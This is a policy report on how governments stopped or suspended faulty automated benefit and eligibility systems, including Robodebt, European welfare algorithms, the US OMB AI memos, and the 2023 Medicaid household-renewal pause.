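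That was possible partly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a claimant in Perth could not have found out that someone in Sydney had already won with the same argument. If the department accepted a loss, it gave up only one debt, but an appeal risked a ruling that carried more weight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions with important legal conclusions, and that the agency have a system for bringing such decisions to senior officials' attention.

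One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, did make the argument public, in an article of April 2018. The article and a tribunal decision that relied on it led officials at Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In a draft that arrived on 14 August 2018, the firm advised that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging. The department paid the invoice but never had the draft finalised. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director who had doubted the scheme since early 2017, raised the draft with her superiors again in December, without result. The scheme continued for 15 months after the draft arrived.

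The Royal Commission proposed a modest fix that would require the department to finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it or record why it had not. A determined official could still record a poor reason. But the Clayton Utz draft seems to have been left unfinished as much through hesitation as through any decision, and a deadline would at least make someone take responsibility for that in writing.

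### The court cases and the halt of November 2019

Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt on 4 February 2019. The government's lawyers advised in March that there was no legal basis for treating her averaged income as her real income. The Department of Human Services could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt from other evidence, reduce it to nil and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, much as it had done after losing in tribunals.

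The lawyers had also recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, for an opinion. The department took five months to prepare and send the question. In the meantime, a second recipient, Deanna Amato, filed a case on 6 June. The Solicitor-General's opinion, which the department received on 24 September, was that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the periods the employer had reported.

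Leon told the minister, Stuart Robert, five weeks later, and the Department of Social Services received the opinion on 7 November. On 8 November, Robert instructed Leon to stop using the tax data as the sole or partial basis for debts. On 19 November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone. It settled Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared as part of the settlement that an average could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

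Two lawsuits that the government expected to lose were close to judgment, though no judge had ordered it to stop. Without the lawsuits, the halt would probably not have happened in 2019, since tribunal members, academics, charities and the department's own staff had made similar arguments with little effect. What was left of the scheme stayed open until 30 June 2020.

### Refunds and compensation

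On the day of the announcement, recipients began a class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was certain to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly kept. The government then announced that it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. About 381,000 people were due $746 million, an average of roughly $1,960 each, and the government cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, counts about 433,000 people with illegitimate debts, so some 50,000 people had a debt on file that the government did not pursue.

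Australia's refunds were a much broader remedy than the American cases produced, and people did not have to sue or complain to receive them. The department had the sums on record, which made repayment easier. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs whose care hours the state had cut shared a $460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing, according to Johnson and colleagues.

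The class action settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement added $112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts the government had already promised, which made up most of the $1.2 billion total reported by The New Daily (2023). After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

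Refunds did little for people who had spent two years being chased by debt collectors. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under Robodebt, and was confident that there had been other such deaths. Officials had resisted stopping the scheme because of its expected savings, which the government had budgeted at $4.77 billion. The scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million.

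### Four European systems

The British Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. Red applications got the most scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove sued, arguing that the tool discriminated and reinforced its own results, since extra scrutiny of a nationality led to more refusals, which then justified more scrutiny. The Home Office responded by suspending the tool on 7 August 2020, before any hearing, and, without admitting the claim, promised to redesign it. In the meantime it kept sorting applications, but used facts about the individual, such as previous travel, instead of nationality.

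In 2021, Rotterdam stopped using a machine-learning model that ranked welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, after the city's own auditor, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, warned that it could produce biased results. The city had used the model since 2017 and investigated people near the top of the ranking. Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* later obtained the model and its training data, and showed in 2023 that being a woman, a parent or a poor speaker of Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had not resumed using the model by then. Like SyRI, the model was used only to select people for investigation, so switching it off interrupted no payments.

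Austria's public employment service planned to score job seekers on their chances of finding work and to concentrate its more expensive help on those with middling scores. The model gave women lower scores because women had done worse in the labour market in the past. In August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch, the data protection authority ordered the service to stop. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the order that December, but three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. Although it was overturned, the order kept the scores from being used on job seekers for years, and the service never put the system into regular national use.

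Amsterdam developed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, and aimed to make it fairer than Rotterdam's model. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality more often, so the developers adjusted the training data. In 2023 the city tried the tool on real applications. According to a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023 and kept its manual process.

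The Amsterdam pilot and the Australian pilot of 2015 both produced unfavourable results. Amsterdam had decided beforehand what it would measure and had not yet promised anyone savings from the tool. The Australian government had already included the savings in its budget, and the department launched the manual version on schedule without a proper evaluation. A pilot is unlikely to stop a system once the government has announced its launch date and expected revenue.

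### What studies of stopped systems can show

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is one of two studies that have tried to find patterns across many such cases. It covers 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. They also studied 12 cases in depth, including Robodebt and SyRI, and interviewed 23 people.

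Thirty-two of the 61 cases concerned policing and law, and 12 concerned fraud in welfare and benefits. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. Agencies cancelled three of the other 43 systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. Nearly three quarters of these 43 systems could therefore have affected people before agencies cancelled them.

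The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked appeared in 31 of the 61 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Most cases had several factors, so the counts don't show which one was decisive. Charities, journalists, tribunal members and litigants had all objected to Robodebt, but only the litigation was followed promptly by a halt.

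Johnson and colleagues drew up timelines for their 40 campaigns, 24 of which had ended in abandonment, and identified six phases: discovery of the system or its harm, diagnosis, publicity, dialogue with the system's owner, a decision, and the aftermath. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones. The Robodebt campaign went through the middle phases several times, with official denials following new evidence.

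The comparison suggests why governments are slow to withdraw benefit systems. Organisations gave up consumer products faster than software that agencies used on people who might not know it existed. A company can also withdraw a chatbot more easily than an agency can remove a program that its other procedures depend on. Press coverage sometimes brought a very quick response. Oregon had used a tool for screening child welfare reports for four years, but decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Decisions took significantly longer, often years, when courts or regulators forced them, though such cases tend to involve the agencies least willing to back down.

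The study also covers what happened to the software afterwards. The predictive policing company PredPol changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, and kept selling to other cities. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one user gave it up, so a product they list as abandoned may still be in use elsewhere.

Neither study shows how likely a faulty system is to be stopped. Redden and colleagues included only systems that someone had paused, cancelled or banned. Suppose 20 of 24 stopped systems had received critical press coverage. Those 20 would be half of the systems exposed if journalists had exposed 40 faulty systems in all, but only a tenth if they had exposed 200. A researcher who looks only at the stopped systems would see the same 20 in either case and could easily conclude that publicity gets faulty systems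 stopped.

Johnson and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because 16 of their 40 systems were still in use. But every case had attracted a public campaign, and they preferred well-documented cases. Their figure of 24 out of 40 is therefore not a success rate for campaigns in general, and it applies even less to faulty systems that nobody had noticed. Like court records, both studies probably miss systems that agencies drop quietly.

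Robodebt shows how much the timing of such a study matters. A researcher collecting stopped systems in 2018 would have left it out, although the press had exposed it, the tribunal had ruled against it and a law firm had advised that its method was unlawful. Two years later it was one of the best-known cases in the field. To learn how often warnings fail, researchers would have to follow every system on a full list of those in use, including the ones nobody complains about. Redden and colleagues could not do that because governments kept no registers of their systems.

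## Rules and agency procedures for suspension, 2019 to 2026

Governments have since begun to keep such registers. US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. Canada had released an early version of a federal AI register by the end of November 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Officials compiled it from existing documents, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions.

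Governments have also written rules that affect when an agency must stop using a system. Most of these rules cover the assessments an agency must complete before and during use. They are much vaguer about who orders a stop, and they contain almost nothing about the people a faulty system has already harmed.

### Canada's plans for an outage

Canada launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019. Federal systems have had to comply since April 2020, except those that departments built or bought before then. The directive covers any software that makes an administrative decision about a person or helps an official make one, including software that only follows fixed rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as such a decision,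 so the directive would probably cover a model like Rotterdam's, which only picked people for investigation.

A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. At the higher levels, a human must make the final decision. A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. An assistant deputy minister, or another person the department's head names, is responsible for meeting the requirements.

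That official has no express duty to stop a system that makes wrong decisions. The closest requirement, in the 2023 text, is that departments with higher-impact systems prepare recovery strategies and continuity plans "should the automated decision system be unavailable". This covers a server failure, but not a system that keeps running while it raises false debts. Still, a department with a good continuity plan would know how to handle cases by hand if somebody decided to switch the software off, which Arkansas seems not to have known in 2018.

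The directive may no longer contain the continuity clause. During a review in 2022, a Government of Canada consultation paper proposed rewording the "contingency requirement" to match the Treasury Board's security policy. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November 2024, left continuity out of the main list of requirements. It added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and every occasion on which staff overrule the system, and to use those records to correct problems. The government adopted amendments on 24 June 2025. Its summary of them lists better testing and monitoring and stronger accountability for senior officials, but does not mention continuity.

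If that was the trade, it probably helped claimants. An outage plan helps only after someone wants to stop the system, and a log of complaints and overrides could give them a reason to. The 2023 text also required departments to keep every released version of any proprietary software they used, which should make it easier to go back to an older version when a new one is faulty.

### The American duty to discontinue

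*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires US federal agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that does not meet a set of minimum practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued this current instruction as memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place.

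A hypothetical case shows how the duty works. A federal agency that pays disability benefits uses a machine-learning model to score claims for fraud, and staff withhold payment from anyone whose claim scores above 80.

The agency must first decide whether the model is high-impact. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, someone's civil rights or access to government services. This applies even if a member of staff signs off each decision. HMRC argued that it did not use automated decision-making because staff withheld each payment. Under this test, that argument would not have been enough by itself to avoid the high-impact classification.

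OMB also presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, deciding continued eligibility and imposing penalties on claimants. But the list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. If an agency began requiring an investigator to spend two hours on each high-scoring claim before withholding anything, it could argue that the investigator's findings, and not the score, are the principal basis. That might well be true if the investigator is careful, but much less so if the investigator is rushing through 60 files, and the agency itself makes the judgment. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary.

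If the model is high-impact, the agency has to:

- test it before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"; and
- let users and the public give feedback.

The impact assessment takes the most work. It must compare the AI with the agency's existing process and describe the data behind the AI, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and then a named official signs to accept the risk. This signature may be the most useful part of the procedure, because under Robodebt so many people could say that the decision was somebody else's.

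An agency that does not follow one of these practices has to stop using "the AI functionality". The wording allows a partial stop. In the example, the agency would have to switch off the fraud score but could keep using the same computer system to calculate and pay benefits.

An agency must stop using a system that does not fully comply, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It would have to turn off an accurate model if it had never written the impact assessment, but it could satisfy most of the requirements for a bad model by completing the paperwork well. In the memo's introduction, OMB also tells agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. OMB does not define the appropriate level or explain what makes a discontinuation safe.

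### Waivers, pilots and fail-safes

The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, after a written risk assessment, if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". South Africa's government told its appeal judges that it faced administrative paralysis without its automated checks, and an American agency could make the same prediction to justify a waiver. The officer who would judge that prediction works for the agency and is also responsible for promoting the use of AI.

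The officer may not delegate the power to grant waivers, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary with its justification, unless a law or government policy prevents it. Waivers have no maximum length, so one can last as long as the officer keeps renewing it.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer has certified them. OMB sets no figure for scale or duration. Robodebt's online version began as a trial with about 1,000 people, which most officials would probably call limited, but those people could still receive false debts. People must be able to opt in and out of a pilot "when possible", though a fraud unit would presumably say that letting them opt out defeats the purpose. The agency must also follow the minimum practices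 "where practicable".

The memo's only automatic safeguard is the fail-safe, a feature that limits the damage when the AI goes wrong. In a benefits program, a sensible fail-safe would keep payments going whenever the software breaks down or returns an impossible value. Agencies must have a fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency that has never had one can argue that it doesn't have to add one.

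### What OMB required in 2024

The Biden administration had set a stricter version of the same duty a year earlier, in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The memo gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put minimum practices in place for AI that affected people's rights or safety, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance". OMB replaced it four months after the deadline, so a system that should have complied by December 2024 had another 16 months from that date.

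The oddest change was to the fail-safe requirement. In 2024, an agency had to provide a fail-safe where a human could not practicably intervene at once. Since 2025, it has had to provide one only where doing so is practicable, so impracticability, which used to trigger the requirement, now excuses an agency from it. OMB kept the footnote illustrating the old rule, which describes a safety mechanism that must act before anyone could approve it, although the footnote no longer fits the sentence it is attached to.

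The earlier memo also required agencies to stop using AI in more situations. They had to stop "as soon as is practicable" if the AI's risks exceeded an acceptable level and they could not reduce those risks enough. They had to stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. They were not to use it at all if testing did not show that it would achieve its expected benefits. A person had to review each system at least once a year and retest it under real conditions, whereas the 2025 memo asks for "periodic" review "where feasible".

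Claimants also lost several protections. In 2024, agencies had to tell people when AI had led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refused benefit, and how to contact the agency and appeal. They also had to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, except for systems used only to detect fraud. The 2025 memo keeps human review and appeals but drops the requirements to notify people and offer a human alternative. People who do not know that software was involved can still appeal, but they are unlikely to suspect the software.

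The older memo was easier on agencies in at least one way. It let them ask OMB for an extension of up to one year if they had a plan for reaching compliance. The 2025 memo has no extension procedure, so an agency that could not comply by April 2026 had to switch the AI off, waive the missing practice or find that the use was not high-impact after all.

### Systems that follow only human-written rules

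Both memos apply only to artificial intelligence and exclude systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". They would therefore leave out a large part of the historical record even if every system described so far had belonged to a US federal agency.

The duty would not have covered Robodebt, because people at the department chose the averaging rule and the software only applied it. It would not have covered Australia's automatic cancellations for job seekers either, since the computer applied a fixed consequence once an official recorded a failure. South Africa's bank check, which compares a month's deposits with R624, would also have been exempt, as would HMRC's travel match if it used only a 12-week threshold. Michigan's MiDAS probably belongs in this group. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a federal appeals court's reference to MiDAS's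 "logic trees", which suggests a programmed series of tests rather than a model that learned from past cases.

OMB's definition of AI would have covered the learned models in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Austria. It probably would have covered Idaho's budget formula too, because the state had derived the amounts statistically from past participants' records. The formula only added adjustments to a constant, but OMB specifies that no system is too simple to count as AI. SyRI cannot be classified because the Dutch state kept the model secret. Whether the definition would have covered Arkansas's algorithm depends on whether the designers wrote its categories themselves or fitted them to data.

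The systems in the first group caused most of the harm. Robodebt alone left hundreds of thousands of people with illegitimate debts, while the Austrian and Amsterdam models never came into regular use.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Anyone can read a fixed rule and compare it with the law, whereas a learned model may behave in ways its developers did not expect, which is the problem AI policy exists to address. If OMB included every rule-based program, agencies would have to write impact assessments for payroll software. But Robodebt went ahead even though its method was so simple that lawyers could see what was wrong with it before it started. Canada avoids the payroll problem by covering only software that makes or supports decisions about people, whatever technique it uses, and OMB could have done the same.

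This distinction works poorly for mixed systems. If Robodebt had used a learned model to choose whom to review first, the memo would have applied to that model but not to the averaging. The agency could have complied fully by switching off the model, which would have changed the order in which it sent out false debts but not stopped them.

### Advice to the states

The memos also do not bind state governments, which run Medicaid, food aid and unemployment insurance largely or partly with federal money. This alone would have exempted Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan from the duty. OMB said in 2024 that agencies did not have to make the minimum practices a condition of federal grants, though it encouraged them to consider doing so.

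The states received advice instead. In April 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services, which funds Medicaid, published a plan for state, local, tribal and territorial agencies that use AI to run benefits (HHS, 2024). The plan draws on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, and lists the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function as one element of safe operation. The department's reason was that an automated system can spread a mistake very quickly.

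The plan has a clearer trigger for suspension than either memo. It says states should stop using an AI if an evaluation finds that it produces inaccurate, biased or disparate results, and should repeat the evaluation for bias at least once a year. HHS also suggested stopping the AI when the staff who are supposed to check its results accept them without proper scrutiny, until the agency has changed the procedure and retrained them. This is unusual and sensible because it treats an inattentive reviewer as a fault in the system. HHS also suggested teaching staff who use an AI tool for benefit calculations to do them without it. HMRC's temporary staff would have benefited from similar training in August 2025.

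None of this is mandatory. HHS extended the same encouragement to automated systems without AI, but said its oversight of those systems had not changed. HHS wrote the plan to fit the 2024 memo, which OMB rescinded a year later.

### Who gives the order, and when

The rules can be compared on the points that matter once somebody has found a fault. The Canadian column follows the 2023 text.

| | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | OMB, 2024 | HHS advice to states | OMB, 2025 |
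|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Trigger | None | Missing practices, excessive risk or discrimination | Inaccurate, biased or disparate results | Missing practices or risk the agency can't mitigate |
| Time limit | None | 1 December 2024; "as soon as is practicable" for excessive risk | None | 3 April 2026 for documenting the practices |
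| Fallback | Continuity plan at higher impact levels | Agency decides how to avoid significant disruption | Human help without interrupting service | Discontinue "safely" |
| Notice to people affected | Explanation of decisions | Notice of an adverse decision that used AI | Notice encouraged | None |

The first row is the most worrying. In the United States, an agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance, can revoke a waiver at any time and can reclassify a system as high-impact, so the officer can remove the agency's grounds for keeping a system. OMB does not state whether the officer can then order the programme's managers to switch it off. It wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, which makes more sense for routine approvals than for a stop, since a junior manager is badly placed to halt a system that the agency's leaders have promised will save money.

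The lack of a time limit matters almost as much. Apart from their one-off deadlines, none of these rules would have shortened the ten months or so that Australia's employment department took to pause its cancellations. A rule could require an agency to suspend adverse decisions within, say, 14 days of a credible warning unless a named official gives written reasons for continuing. The official might still choose to continue, and sometimes that would be the right decision.

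None of the rules requires an agency to review past decisions after it stops using a system. The rules provide for appeals, but these help only the people who appeal. In 2024, agencies had to notify affected people that AI had contributed to a decision, but did not have to tell them later that the AI had been faulty. Of the six steps of a stop, OMB specifies the restart most clearly, because an agency may use the AI again once it complies.

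OMB leaves the details to the agencies. By 30 September 2025, 180 days after the 2025 memo, each had to publish a plan showing how it would comply, and it must publish another every two years until 2036. This duty covers every agency that runs or funds benefits, including the Social Security Administration and the departments of Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Labor and Veterans Affairs. The memo does not require a named officer, a time limit for a later stop or a letter to the people affected, so an agency can leave all three out of its plan.

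Claimants can't easily make an agency stop using AI that it should have discontinued under the 2025 memo. The memo governs the agencies' own conduct and, in OMB's words, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Pressure to stop has to come from inside the agency, from OMB or from a lawsuit on some other legal ground.

### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that such a ground already exists. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's benefits without due process. Since the Supreme Court's 1976 ruling in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges have decided how much process is due by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

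The argument depends on the risk of a wrong decision. If an agency has never measured how often its software is wrong, neither it nor a judge can weigh that risk. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process in itself. They want agencies to first measure how well people do the job, then compare the software with that, and keep measuring for as long as it runs, because the law, the data and the claimants all change. The more a system decides by itself, the more rigorous the testing should be.

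Relying on due process would close two of the gaps in the OMB memos, because due process binds the states and protects claimants whether or not the software meets OMB's definition of AI. In 2016, a court held that Idaho's formula violated due process.

It would also help with slow detection, as an invented example shows. A system refuses 1,000 people a month. When experienced staff do the same work, 5% of their refusals are wrong, and the agency wants to know if the software does much worse. Each month, staff decide 50 randomly chosen refusals again from scratch, and the agency raises an alarm if six or more were wrong.

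If the software is no worse than the staff, the chance of a false alarm in any month is:

**P(6 or more wrong out of 50, at a 5% error rate) ≈ 4%**

That is about one false alarm every two years. If the software in fact gets 20% of its refusals wrong, then:

**P(6 or more wrong out of 50, at a 20% error rate) ≈ 95%**

The agency would almost certainly notice within a month or two, for the price of 50 manual decisions a month.

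But the sample can reveal errors only if the people who redo the decisions would recognise a wrong one. Staff who shared the Australian agencies' belief that automatic cancellations were lawful would have passed all 50 decisions. Some reviewers would have to come from outside the programme, and at least one should be a lawyer.

The best evidence that government can test the accuracy of its answers comes from the telephone helpline of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In 1978 a congressional committee asked federal auditors to test the helpline, and they found that about 87% of its answers were correct. The IRS objected to the auditors' methods and built its own system of test calls ten years later. By 2023 it reported that about 90% of its answers on tax law were accurate. In 1989 the IRS tried out software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and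 early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The auditors then pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The Office of Management and Budget refused to pay for more of the experiment until the IRS had done further testing. This was also a suspension, and it came before the software had spread through the agency.

A helpline is easier to evaluate than a benefit decision, because a tester can ask a question whose answer is already known. To check a disability claim, a reviewer has to go through the whole file again, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Still, a benefit agency could recheck 50 files a month.

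Courts have been slow to demand this kind of measurement. In the federal litigation over MiDAS, as Ho and colleagues recount, the judges refused to let people accused of fraud sue as a class, which left four plaintiffs. The appeals court then ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because existing law had not clearly established that the notices and appeals were inadequate. The judges examined the wording of letters much more than how the fraud detection worked. Michigan's own courts were more receptive. In a Missouri case that came closer, people had lost food aid because they couldn't get through to an understaffed office for a compulsory interview, and the judge ordered the agency to report its average call waiting times and the share of refusals that resulted from missed interviews.

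Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law contains an explicit and binding duty to evaluate, and they consider legislation, formal rulemaking and purchasing contracts as ways to create one. Contracts may be the quickest. In separate guidance on buying AI, OMB already encourages agencies to require suppliers to return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. The states have less existing policy to build on. California's form for reviewing large IT contracts has yes-or-no questions about whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's standards. New York's AI policy for state agencies mentions testing only once, when it lists using AI without thoroughly checking its accuracy as an example of an unacceptable practice.

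A serious objection is that nobody evaluates the human system. Almost half of the refusals of food aid in 2023 were wrong or came without adequate notice, and in 2021 fewer than 40% of researchers' calls to state unemployment offices reached a person. If agencies have to show only that their software works, they may keep a bad manual process because no one will ask them about it. Ho and colleagues take this seriously. They criticise the 2024 memo for demanding too much before launch, and want to exempt small pilots that have a reliable fallback, which OMB's 2025 pilot exemption does not require. Requiring every benefit agency to measure its wrong refusals, whether made by software or staff, would answer the objection better but cost more.

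Evaluation also does little to reduce decision delay. Before Robodebt began, Australian officials found that averaged debts rarely matched debts calculated by hand, but they had no rule for acting on that finding and went ahead with the scheme. If the agency in the example had set a written rule beforehand that six wrong refusals out of 50 would suspend the system, and named who would suspend it, its managers would at least have had to break that rule to keep using the system.

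## Pausing the penalty while the software runs, 2023 to 2026

An agency can obey a rule to suspend a system only if it can manage without that system for a while. Before the pandemic, TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, handled about 400,000 applications a year. Each month it also handled 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 checks on people whose circumstances had changed. In 2019 it launched a computer system that could approve many of these cases overnight. The two older systems could not make automated decisions. If TennCare had switched off the new system because it was wrongly ending some people's coverage, sick people who had just applied would have had to wait for somebody to read their forms.

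Agencies sometimes leave the software running and pause one of its consequences, as Australia's employment department did with the cancellation of job seekers' payments. In the largest example, the US federal government told about 30 states in 2023 to stop cutting off certain Medicaid recipients who had not returned a form.

### How a child lost coverage over a parent's form

States must check every year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. They suspended these checks, and most terminations, from 18 March 2020 to 1 April 2023 under federal pandemic rules. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) rose from 71 million to 94 million over roughly the same period, according to the federal audit office, GAO. States then had about a year to catch up on the checks.

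A state first tries to renew each person's coverage from data it already holds. If the data are sufficient, the person doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise the state sends a form and ends the coverage if nobody returns it. Officials call this a procedural termination. It can end coverage for people who still qualify, because the state hasn't determined whether they do.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, gives an example in *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023). A mother lives with her four-year-old son in a state where Medicaid covers adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level and children up to 210%. The state's data put the household's income at 200%. The son qualifies at that income, so the state must renew his coverage without asking the family for anything. The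 state sends the mother a form because her income appears to be over the adult limit, but the data may be wrong or she may qualify in some other way. In the example, she doesn't return the form.

| | Mother | Son |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit | 133% | 210% |
| Household income on file | 200% | 200% |
| Correct result | Loses coverage after notice | Keeps coverage |
| Result when the state tests the household | Loses coverage | Loses coverage |

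Some states' systems made a single decision for the whole household. Because the mother needed a form, they sent one covering both her and her son, and when it didn't come back, they ended coverage for both. A mother who knew she now earned too much for Medicaid had little reason to fill in the form, but if she didn't, her son lost his insurance too.

This fault could affect many families because the income limits for children were much higher than those for adults. In most states the adult limit was 133% or lower. The median limit for children was 255%, and all but two states covered children up to at least 200%. The fault also affected families who all met the income limits if the state lacked a document, such as proof of residency, for one member. Federal regulations already required states to decide each person's renewal separately, so states could correct the fault without a change in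 the law.

### The federal order to pause

On 30 August 2023, five months after renewals restarted, CMS wrote to every state. Any state with the fault had to stop procedural terminations for the people affected, reinstate those it had already cut off and repair its system. Until the repair was finished, it also had to use a temporary safeguard. It could have staff check the households that had not replied and renew eligible members by hand, suspend renewals for all households with more than one member, or extend the affected people's coverage for up to 12 months. States had until 13 September to report how many people were affected and what they planned to do.

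CMS also set rules for states whose records were too poor for a narrow pause. A state that could not quickly tell which family members it had wrongly cut off had to reinstate the whole household. If it chose to suspend renewals but could not identify the affected households, it had to suspend all renewals. The burden of poor records therefore fell on the state, and some ineligible adults presumably kept their coverage longer.

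Reinstated people got their coverage back from the day they lost it. The state had to tell them how to get unpaid medical bills covered and could not make them prove their eligibility first. OMB's two memos on federal AI contain no similar requirements.

CMS could enforce its instructions because states that broke the renewal rules risked losing the temporary increase in federal Medicaid funding they were receiving. CMS could also demand a corrective action plan and fine a state that failed to submit one or carry it out. It offered to pay 90% of the cost of approved repairs.

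By 21 September 2023, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported the fault (Kozminski, *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements*, 2023). They had to pause procedural terminations for the people affected unless they could otherwise protect those who were eligible (Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health, *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*). That day CMS announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage (*Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*, 2023), but the states had given only preliminary estimates by then. A later GAO summary puts the number of eligible people who lost coverage through the fault at about 420,000, which is probably the better figure.

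The announcement came three weeks after the letter, while states were still processing reinstatements. Repair times varied by state. Daniel Tsai, the federal Medicaid director, said some states would be ready to resume all renewals by the end of September and others would need months, according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid to be reinstated for nearly 500000 people mistakenly removed*. Maine paused procedural terminations in August 2023 and did not plan to resume them until mid-2024, though it may have had other reasons for such a long pause.

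The order covered only a small share of the people who lost coverage over paperwork. *Where Medicaid unwinding and disenrollments stand at the one year mark* reports that 20.1 million people lost coverage, about 69% of them for procedural reasons. That is almost 14 million people, and the 420,000 are about 3% of them. Many of the others had probably found a job with insurance or knew they no longer qualified. But some were surely eligible people who had moved or misunderstood the form, and a pause aimed at the household fault did not help them.

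The share of terminations that were procedural varied widely between states. It was 93% in Nevada and New Mexico but 22% in Maine, where the long pause would have lowered it. The letter may also have helped indirectly, by making states examine how they renewed people automatically. Automatic renewals rose from about 25% of completed checks in April 2023 to about 47% in December, though other improvements may explain some of the rise.

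### Tennessee's eligibility system

The pandemic rules had been a much larger partial stop than the one CMS ordered in 2023. For three years, most people could not lose Medicaid even if the software found them ineligible. States could have used the time to find faults in their eligibility checks, but many evidently did not. GAO's *Medicaid* (2024) reports that federal officials found many states checking eligibility improperly after the pause, and that some had done so before the pandemic.

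Tennessee's case is unusually well documented because people who had lost coverage sued the state. The consulting firm Deloitte built TennCare's new system, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which went live statewide on 30 May 2019. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes TEDS as a series of programmed rules that can decide eligibility without human intervention.

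One fault affected people who had once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Some of them keep Medicaid under special rules that ignore part of their later income. For several months, TEDS did not consistently load the information identifying these people. Michael Hill qualified under a rule for adults disabled since childhood, but TEDS put him in a category that ignored less of his income. It then found his income too high and started to terminate his coverage. Until 2020, staff had to look elsewhere in the data for the missing information, and did not always do so.

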